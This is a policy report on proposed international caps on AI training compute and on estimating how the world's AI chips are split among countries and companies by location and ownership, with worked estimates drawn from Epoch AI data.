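# The share of world AI compute that an international training cap would cover

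## Training caps, AI chips and the states outside a treaty

A training cap is a treaty rule that forbids training an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such rules since 2023, mostly because they fear that companies will build an AI system far more capable than people and lose control of it. No such treaty is in force. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, so its effect would depend on where the world's AI chips are and who controls them.

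### Why training takes so many chips

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses billions or trillions of numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network scores well on its training tasks. Each step takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. The largest training runs take more than 10^26 FLOP, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

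FLOP, which measures the total work that goes into a model, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures a machine's speed in operations per second. Some authors add to the confusion by writing the speed as FLOPS, with a capital S.

AI chips, also known as accelerators, are processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend. Because their speeds vary widely, analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, sets one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) for 16-bit numbers.

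At that speed one H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Developers therefore divide a training run among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results continually and so need very fast connections. A set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one training run is a cluster. For a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the sum goes like this:

10,000 × 990 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s

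10^24 FLOP ÷ (9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s) ≈ 101,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

That time assumes the cluster runs at full speed. Real clusters lose a lot of speed waiting for data, and at half speed the job takes a little over two days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI treaties, puts the power draw of such a cluster at about 10 megawatts.

A training cap is conceivable only because AI training depends on hardware. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, but AI chips are expensive and come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In principle, inspectors can therefore count the chips, monitor them and find out roughly what they are being used for.

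### Capping computation instead of capability

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, has drafted an example international agreement that limits the FLOP used in training, although its concern is what a model can do. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows a model's capabilities until after training, by which time a dangerous model already exists. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a run before it starts, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips.

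The drawback is that FLOP is only a rough measure of capability. Better data or a better algorithm can produce a stronger model from less computation, and some gains come after the main training run or while the model is in use. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and adds that recent data suggest a faster fall. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would produce roughly what 9 × 10^24 FLOP produces today. A cap therefore gets looser over time unless somebody lowers it or slows the research behind these gains.

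Governments have used compute thresholds to impose duties on developers, but not to forbid anything. The first was in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models above 10^25 FLOP. Some treaty proposals take a similar approach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a threshold above which development would need oversight. A strict training cap would go further and prohibit all training above the threshold, with no option to apply for a permit.

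### Four proposals and what they forbid

MIRI staff wrote the strictest and most detailed draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and would be monitored. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run. People could keep using existing models of any size, and the draft allows for exceptions such as self-driving cars and medical tools.

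MIRI's draft would also regulate hardware. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not find every cluster this small, but it reasons that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips, buyers and exports that would halt training beyond a critical threshold. Its figure of 10^25 FLOP is less settled than the others, because the paper gives it as an example of an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny and recommends that an expert panel revise the limit regularly. Koopmanschap and Barten nonetheless list it as a strict cap, which is presumably the intention, since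 Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers.

Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025) propose a much higher cap in *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from developing superhuman AI for 20 years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would forbid training above 10^27 FLOP and processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, and require licences from 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s. The speed limit, equal to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, accounts for much of the restriction, because a cluster running at that speed would take more than three years to reach the limit on total FLOP. Miotti had earlier helped to write *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose moratorium began at 10^24 FLOP, so the cap he proposes has risen by a factor of a thousand.

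Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes the same cap of 10^27 FLOP but a different speed limit, 10^20 FLOP/s, which applies to running a finished model. The limit is meant to prevent an AI system from thinking too fast for people to supervise, and it is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100s working for one system. Aguirre also counts FLOP more broadly than is usual. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, the total for a small model trained on a larger model's output includes the training computation of both. A developer therefore could not evade the cap by training a large model and releasing only the smaller one.

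| Proposal | Total training FLOP forbidden above | Speed forbidden above | Allowed only under licence, monitoring or reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | none | training above 10^22 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | no separate level |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^19 FLOP/s | above 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
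| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 FLOP/s | above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |

The thousandfold spread in the first column reflects a disagreement about how to act under uncertainty. MIRI says that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, and concludes that the cap should be well below what today's best models used. MIRI acknowledges that even this is a gamble, because it assumes that existing algorithms cannot produce superhuman AI with 10^24 FLOP.

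Besides the useful models the world would forgo, the main drawback of a low cap is that it is harder to police. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000, and MIRI estimates that a run at its cap would cost only around a million dollars. Many governments, companies and universities could afford that. A cap of 10^27 FLOP leaves far fewer actors to monitor, but it permits every model up to that size, and Aguirre accepts that a limit on computation is unlikely to prevent socially disruptive AI unless the limit is quite low.

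### The caps beside recent models

The lowest cap, 10^24 FLOP, would have forbidden two well-known models of 2025 that a 10^25 cap would have allowed. Scher and colleagues put training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. Neither was the most powerful model of its year.

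The leading models are larger. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to the Scher draft, cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. So the second-lowest cap would rule out repeating a training run more than three years old.

Both of the proposed 10^27 FLOP caps were initially above the largest training runs. Aguirre noted in March 2025 that no trained system had reached that figure, and estimates from around the time of the Scher draft put the largest runs at about 5 × 10^26, half of it. Developers publish few numbers, so the position in 2026 is less certain and can only be estimated roughly from the trend. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite growth of 1.5 billion times over fourteen years in the computation behind top models, or about 4.5 times a year. One more year at that pace takes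 5 × 10^26 to a little over 2 × 10^27. If the trend held, the largest models of 2026 already exceed the highest proposed caps. The research group Epoch AI forecast in 2024, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 200 times those caps, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade.

All four proposals would therefore probably stop the leading companies from training their next models in the usual way. They differ in how far below the frontier they would hold new training, and that difference matters a great deal for states that do not sign.

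### Parties, holdouts and the chips they hold

Under the Scher draft, each state that joins the treaty (a party) promises not to train above the cap and not to let anyone else do so within its jurisdiction. A state that stays outside (a holdout) makes no such promise, so a company there could lawfully train a model of any size its chips allowed.

The drafters, Scher and colleagues, write that a halt has to extend to all countries to be effective. They roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the cap elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are guesses based on the state of the race in 2025, and they cover only the time needed to catch up with the frontier of the day. It is unknown how much longer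 it would take to get from there to superhuman AI.

Most of the remedies target the supply of chips. The Scher draft would have parties restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement, then impose sanctions. As a last resort, it would permit narrow cyber or military operations against a facility developing superhuman AI. Aguirre's version pairs export controls on non-signatories with technical help for signatories. Export controls can stop a non-signatory from getting new chips, but they don't affect the chips it already has. The installed stock (all AI chips delivered and still usable at a given date) therefore matters more at the start of a treaty than a single year's sales.

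*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a cap works only if models trained below the threshold remain harmless and advanced models require large clusters that somebody is monitoring. A large cluster in a state outside the treaty defeats the second condition even if no one violates the treaty.

The seriousness of the problem depends on two quantities. The first is coverage, the fraction of the world's installed stock of AI chips that would fall under the treaty's rules, given a particular coalition of parties. This depends partly on whether chips are counted by owner or by location, since a company in one country can own chips in another. The second is how much computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, can remain outside the rules before a holdout could use it to exceed the cap.

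A treaty can cover a high percentage of the world's AI chips and still leave enough outside it to reach a training cap. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not only from their share of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A coalition that covered 99 percent of them would leave about 200,000 outside. A cluster of about 10,000 H100s, a twentieth of that number, could reach the lowest of the four caps in 28 hours.

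## What it means for a country to hold compute

To say how many AI chips a treaty would cover, somebody has to assign every chip to a country. A single chip can stand in one country, belong to a company from another and work for a developer in a third, so the answer depends on what "holding" compute means. Four meanings are worth separating:

- Hosted compute: the AI chips physically located in a country.
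- Owned compute: the AI chips that belong to a country's companies or government, wherever they stand.
- Compute under a government's command: the chips that it can legally order somebody to switch off, hand over or open to inspectors.
- Compute in use by a country's developers: the chips on which they train and run models, often over the internet from another country.

Throughout the AI industry, activity often takes place in a different country from the one whose companies own it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, linked companies with headquarters in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss territory to only one. In Vietnam, they linked local firms to one position and activity on the territory to four. They add that neither kind of link alone establishes government control. Nobody appears to have estimated how much compute each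 government could legally command, which would be hard because it depends on emergency powers, company law and how far a country's courts can reach abroad.

One company can also own compute that another uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, yet both own very little hardware. They rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

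### Three test cases

When an American cloud company runs a data center in Malaysia, Malaysia hosts the chips and the United States owns them, in the sense that an American company does. Both governments have some control over them. Malaysia can send in the police or cut the power, while the US government can give orders to the parent company and refuse export licences for future chips. If the two governments disagree, the company may have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

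If a Chinese developer rents those chips, their location and ownership stay the same, but the resulting model is Chinese. The Chinese government can order the developer to stop, though it has no power over the machines, and the cloud company can cut the developer off. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that American export controls generally permit such rentals, with limits on the customer and the purpose. That may already be out of date. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) discusses a new American export rule and further bills on the way, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips rented over the internet.

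A smuggled chip is harder to assign to a country because its paperwork is false. A dealer may buy the chip legally in Southeast Asia and ship it to China, while sales records still show a Southeast Asian customer. The chip is physically in China, and the Chinese government could command it if it knew the chip was there.

| Case | Hosted by | Owned by | Under the command of | In use by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
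| American cloud company's data center in Malaysia | Malaysia | United States | Malaysia directly, the United States through the company | customers anywhere |
| Chinese developer renting chips there | Malaysia | United States | the same two governments; China commands only the developer | China |
| Chip smuggled into China | China | a Chinese buyer, though records may name someone else | China, if it knows of the chip | probably China |

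### Why location matters most for a cap

Inspectors need to enter the data center, and the host government decides whether they can. The host also controls the electricity supply. If it wants to train a large model despite the treaty, it can seize any chips inside its borders, whoever owns them. The Scher draft ties each party's duty to police others to its jurisdiction, which is strongest in its own territory.

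Ownership gives a treaty less control over chips than location does. A member country can forbid its companies to train above the cap anywhere in the world, which extends the rules to some chips in countries that have not joined. If the United States joined and Malaysia did not, an American company would probably keep its Malaysian data center within the cap. The company could not stop Malaysia from seizing the data center, but it could withhold the software updates, spare parts and engineers needed to keep a large cluster running.

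Renting chips remotely matters mainly because it can let developers avoid the cap. A developer from a country outside the agreement is covered when it rents chips in a member country, because the member can inspect the data center. But a developer from a member country could rent chips in a country outside the agreement, train above the cap there and download the finished weights. To prevent this, member countries have to regulate what their developers do abroad as well as what happens in their own data centers.

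A coverage estimate should start from hosted compute and then separately show the chips that parties' companies own in holdouts. Chips smuggled into China also need separate treatment. If China joined, the treaty would cover them on paper, but they could remain undeclared compute, meaning chips in a party's territory that nobody has reported to inspectors and that inspectors have not found. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest among American policymakers in location verification, methods for checking where a chip is. For now, analysts have to infer locations, and much of the best data is about owners.

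### Stock, sales and chips in operation

The installed stock includes chips from several years of sales, but most of its capacity now comes from a single year's sales. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the capacity that December came from chips less than a year old.

A country's share of the world's stock of AI compute can change quickly. Suppose a country begins the year with 10 percent of the stock and buys 5 percent of the chips sold that year. If the world's stock triples, the country ends the year with under 7 percent, even without losing any chips. The American share has been rising. The United States accounts for 72 percent of all the AI compute acquired since 2022, but 78 percent of the additions in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch's trade data as reported by 何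 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report.

Some of the AI chips that have been sold are not yet running. Nvidia and other sellers often book a sale when the hardware reaches the firm that assembles the servers. The chips must then be shipped to a data center and installed, and installation takes weeks or months. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were running if the delay between sale and operation is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

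Chips can also sit in storage for other reasons. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report of about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Stored chips can't train models, but a government that wanted to break a cap could install them within months. For a treaty, chips sold are therefore a better measure of a country's compute than chips running, except in the first few weeks.

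Announced capacity is much less certain than existing capacity and does not belong in a coverage estimate. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, forecasts internally that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Much of that does not exist yet, and plans change. Federal Reserve staff (2026) chart existing and planned clusters separately, and leave China out of the planned chart because so little information is available. An announced data center has no chips in it, so a treaty that halted chip sales could keep it empty.

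### Five ways to count the chips

Almost every public estimate of national shares now comes from Epoch AI, which has published five relevant datasets. They count different things.

| Dataset | What it can say about a country | Coverage of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPU clusters (discontinued) | clusters located there | 10–20% in March 2025 |
| AI chip sales | nothing directly, only the world total | the large majority, from five chip designers |
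| AI chip owners | chips that its companies own | the same chips, with a sizeable "Other" category |
| AI data centers | large sites located there | about 26% in March 2026, 46% in December 2026 |
| AI chip imports | chips that arrived or were made there | most chips since 2022 |

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues described the cluster list in a 2025 paper. They ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", used the language model GPT-4o to extract cluster names from the results, and added machines from public rankings. They then looked up each cluster's chips, owner and location by hand. The list grew to more than 500 entries before Epoch AI discontinued it.

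The list's weakness is that it depends on public information. Epoch AI considered the overall distribution broadly representative, but the Federal Reserve staff treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. If the United States hosted 80 percent of compute and China 20 percent, and the list included a fifth of American capacity but only a tenth of Chinese capacity, it would show China with 11 percent. The public version also hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their specifications to one significant figure, so 14,000 chips would appear as 10,000.

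The chip sales data avoid this problem by starting from the sellers. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain how they estimate the output of five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia and AMD they start from revenue and divide by price. AMD's data center division, for example, took in $2.83 billion in the second quarter of 2024, and they attribute about 36 percent of that to AI chips. If all of those were MI300X chips, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, the calculation would be:

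$2.83 billion × 0.36 ≈ $1.02 billion

$1.02 billion ÷ $15,000 ≈ 68,000 chips

$1.02 billion ÷ $10,000 ≈ 102,000 chips

The actual model covers several chip types and runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. Google doesn't disclose how many chips it buys, so the model estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner. For Huawei, the model relies on outside analysts, whose estimates differ widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while Epoch settled on about 800,000.

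Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals mostly span a factor of about two. The sales data omit smaller chip designers, which makes the total too low, and do not subtract retired chips, which makes it too high, but both errors are probably small. The bigger limitation for a treaty is that sales figures do not show where the chips went.

The chip owners dataset divides the same chips among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not the developer that uses them. Its "China" category means companies based in mainland China, not the Chinese government. Smuggled chips appear as a separate estimate that users have to switch on.

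The five largest American buyers are fairly easy to identify and, by Epoch AI's estimate, owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025. The "Other" category is harder to break down by country because it mixes smaller cloud companies from many countries with research institutes and businesses that buy their own chips. It also includes many "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for investments that governments outside the United States support. These projects made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies seem to own most of them. The data on owners are therefore thin for the middle-ranking countries whose membership of a treaty might be in doubt. The data also exclude location by design, and Epoch AI notes that American cloud companies commonly build abroad.

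To find out where chips are, Epoch built a database of individual data centers. Epoch AI's researchers learn of a site from news, company statements or satellite images, then estimate its power supply from building permits and the cooling equipment visible from above. At a Google site in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. From the power they can estimate the number of chips. They put each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 147 megawatts. With Epoch's standard allowances for cooling and other equipment, and Nvidia's specifications for the Blackwell chips there (1.2 kilowatts and about 2.5 H100-equivalents each), the sum is:

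147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW for computing equipment

105 MW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 50,000 chips

50,000 × 2.5 = 125,000 H100-equivalents

An estimate dated 3 December 2026 puts the coverage of Epoch's database at 46 percent of the world's compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, so the database may include most of the world's compute or miss most of it. Some sites are more likely to be missing than others. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to overlook, and some Amazon buildings have no cooling fans visible from above. Epoch also sets a lower size threshold for sites outside the United States to make the database more balanced, so adding up the sites by country would tend to understate the American share.

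The newest dataset, which Epoch launched in October 2026, comes closest to measuring hosted compute for the whole world. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes it as an estimate from global customs records and domestic production data, and explains that this is feasible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips cross at least one border and leave a record.

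The product categories in customs records were not designed with AI in mind, so Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, built a language model tool to identify which American trade codes belong to AI infrastructure. Waugh found that Mexico and Taiwan account for about half of American trade in these products. A chip may pass through a server factory in one country on its way to another, so analysts have to avoid counting it twice.

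Smuggling is the worst source of error, because trade records can be false or missing. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst who used only the Malaysian records would count most of those servers as still in Malaysia.

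These methods are less independent than they look, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. The estimate of Amazon's chip sales relies heavily on two sites in the data center database. That database relies on the owners data for its guesses about which chips are in a building, and on the sales total for the estimate of its own coverage. The customs data are mostly new evidence, so agreement between them and the owners data is stronger evidence.

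### The world total in late 2026

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million is a count of H100-equivalents, not physical chips, and covers sales through the end of 2025. It is consistent with Epoch AI's "roughly 20 million". Epoch AI's earlier announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, gave more than 15 million in January 2026, close to the later estimate of 16 million for the end of September 2025.

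The total has grown a lot since. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100-equivalents, the difference between 20 million and 16 million. Carrying that forward gives a rough update:

Growth per quarter: 2.5^(1/4) ≈ 1.26

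Sales in the first three quarters of 2026: 5.0 + 6.3 + 7.9 ≈ 19 million

Stock at the end of September 2026: 20.2 + 19 ≈ 39 million H100-equivalents

On the same trend, the stock would reach about 50 million by the end of December. If installation takes one quarter, about 32 million were in operation at the end of September.

Two other figures suggest that this is about right. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 over a year. If the total stock grew at that rate, it would rise from 16 million in September 2025 to about 42 million a year later. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is about a quarter of the 7.9 million projected above, close to Google's share of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

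The projection could still be off by several million. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales had stayed at 4 million a quarter, the September total would be about 32 million. Forty million is a reasonable round estimate for autumn 2026. If 1% of that were left uncovered, it would amount to 400,000 H100-equivalents, twice as much as 1% at the end of 2025.

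### How the choice of measure changes national shares

A country's share of world AI compute depends on whether analysts count chips or add up their computing power. 何 reports that China had about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

A chip's computing power depends on the number format, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, about twice its 16-bit speed. MIRI's draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent by the 16-bit speed, and Epoch AI defines it by the 8-bit speed. Most chips count as the same number of H100-equivalents under either definition, because halving the precision doubles their speed just as it doubles the H100's.

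Huawei's main chip, the Ascend 910C, is a possible exception. Its 16-bit speed is about 800 trillion operations per second, or 0.8 of an H100's. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed, so Epoch assumes it is double the 16-bit speed. If the chip were no faster at 8-bit than at 16-bit, it would count as 0.4 of an H100 under Epoch's definition, and the 460,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch attributes to the 910C in 2025 would fall to 230,000. The total under MIRI's definition would not change.

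Measuring chips by memory speed instead of arithmetic speed can greatly change the estimate of a country's compute. When a finished model answers questions, the limit is often how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, not how fast it can calculate. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with little arithmetic power, to satisfy American export rules, but with very fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts about 1.5 million H20s into 224,000 H100-equivalents, while noting that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for running models. Nvidia's specifications give the H20 about 1.2 times the memory speed of an H100, so by that measure the same chips would count as about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, eight times as many.

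Analysts also measure compute by electric power, which is easier to observe from outside. But newer chips do more computation per watt, so power overstates the share of any country with older or less efficient chips. Epoch AI's figures show that OpenAI needed roughly 1,900 watts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and about 1,100 in 2025. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, but how much computing power that represents depends heavily on which chips they were.

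Arithmetic speed is the most suitable measure for a training cap, because the cap limits arithmetic operations, but the speeds come from chip data sheets. By rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, though Epoch AI cautions that the ratings may not reflect real performance. A country whose chips run slower than rated would need more chips, or more time, to reach the cap than its share of H100-equivalents implies.

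## The United States and American-owned chips abroad

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and American companies own a further share in other countries. The amount in the United States is fairly well known, but the amount American companies own abroad has to be worked out by subtraction, and the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

### The American share by location

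The oldest estimate comes from the discontinued cluster list. In May 2025, according to Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the performance of all known GPU clusters, and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares, despite their long-standing strength in scientific supercomputing.

The customs method of October 2026 used very different evidence and produced a similar American figure, 72 percent of the compute acquired since 2022. On the same basis, Epoch AI puts China's share at about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself.

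| Location | Cluster list, May 2025 | Customs method, chips since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 72% |
| China | 15% | 10% |
| Everywhere else | 10% | 18% |

The close match for the United States is partly luck, because the two figures describe different dates. Since the United States took 78 percent of the additions in the first half of 2026, its share must have been lower before then. Suppose the 72 percent runs to the middle of 2026, when the world's stock was about 31.5 million H100-equivalents (20.2 million at the end of 2025, plus projected sales of 11.3 million):

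In the United States by mid-2026: 0.72 × 31.5 million ≈ 22.7 million

Added there in the first half of 2026: 0.78 × 11.3 million ≈ 8.8 million

American share at the end of 2025: 13.9 million ÷ 20.2 million ≈ 69 percent

At similar dates, the cluster list was probably at least six points higher than the customs method. The list's poor coverage of China would explain a difference in that direction. More surprisingly, China's share was still higher in the list than under the customs method, probably in part because it has fallen since May 2025 as American companies have bought so much compute. The rest of the world's share in the list was only 10 percent, perhaps because medium-sized installations in many countries attracted little publicity.

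The customs figure could also be too high. Nanos and colleagues believe that the United States is the largest source of chips re-exported to China. If exporters hid those shipments, the customs method would still count the chips as American. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, by all routes. Even if all of them had passed through the United States, the American share at that date would fall only from 69 to about 66 percent.

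### Five companies with 71 percent

AI compute is more concentrated by owner than by location. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, all American companies, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The industry calls these companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. All but Meta rent out much of their capacity as cloud computing.

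| Company | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% | its own TPUs, some Nvidia |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | Nvidia |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12% | Nvidia and its own Trainium |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | Nvidia |

Google leads because it designs its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs alone amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents. Excluding smuggled chips, all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world total, about as much as Oracle.

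The combined share is more reliable than the split between the companies. Nvidia does not publish what each customer buys, but it has repeatedly disclosed that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides that half among them with the help of financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Oracle, the hardest case, spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, roughly half as much as Meta, which on its own would suggest about 6 percent of Nvidia's data center sales. But Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of its money on computing equipment, so Epoch AI raised its share to 7 or 8 percent.

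Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also defines ownership loosely. Some data centers belong partly to outside investors or to the site's developer, and the paper assigns them to owners without strict legal criteria. This matters less for a training cap than for accounting, because the company that operates the machines must obey the cap.

The AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in its two Colossus data centers at the end of 2025, nearly 3 percent of the world's stock. Together, xAI and the five hyperscalers held 74 percent. 何 notes that Epoch AI had earlier credited the United States with about 75 percent of frontier AI capacity at the end of 2025. The American-owned share is probably higher, because smaller cloud companies and ordinary businesses also own chips.

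### How much stands outside the United States

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of American-owned compute abroad. Comparing the American-owned share of world AI compute with the share hosted in the United States at the end of 2025 gives a rough figure.

The hyperscalers and xAI owned 74 percent of the world's stock and Chinese companies 5 percent, which leaves 21 percent for everyone else. If none of those remaining owners were American, the American total would be 74 percent. If half of that compute belonged to American firms, it would be about 85 percent. One also has to allow for foreign-owned chips inside the United States. They are probably few, but Nanos and colleagues point out that even Chinese companies may lawfully build data centers there and use them from abroad. Allowing up to 2 percent of the world's stock for such chips gives:

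Low estimate: 74 − 69 = 5 percent of the world's stock

High estimate: 85 − (69 − 2) = 18 percent

That would be 2 million to 7 million of the about 39 million H100-equivalents projected for September 2026. Small errors in the inputs could change this estimate a lot, because it subtracts one large uncertain number from another. Epoch AI has also described the hyperscalers' share as "about two-thirds", and if that were the better figure, the low estimate would fall almost to zero.

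Data on individual sites weakly favour the lower half of the range. Epoch AI charts the growth of dozens of large data centers, and the only one abroad with a named American owner is Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia, at 84,000 H100-equivalents. American companies use other foreign sites that they don't own. Microsoft uses 32,000 H100-equivalents in Sines, Portugal, that belong to the British cloud company Nscale, and OpenAI is to use the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, which belongs to the Emirati company G42. If American companies own millions of H100-equivalents abroad, most of them must be in smaller cloud data centers, which Epoch's database tends to miss.

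About 10 percent of the world's stock, or 4 million H100-equivalents, is a reasonable working figure. Anyone who relies on it should check whether their conclusion would still hold if the figure were half as large.

### What Washington can order abroad

Besides giving orders to American parent companies, Washington can use export controls. These apply to the chip itself, so a Malaysian company that buys Nvidia hardware has to follow American rules about who may use it and where it may go next.

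A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended these controls to remote rental. The rule aims to stop Chinese developers from getting around the limits on physical exports by using data centers in third countries, according to a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

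The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that now requires a licence for advanced chips if they are for a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, but the exporter has to report the transaction. Over time, those reports should give the US government a partial record of where American-owned chips are.

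The industry has reacted strongly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They add that data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects.

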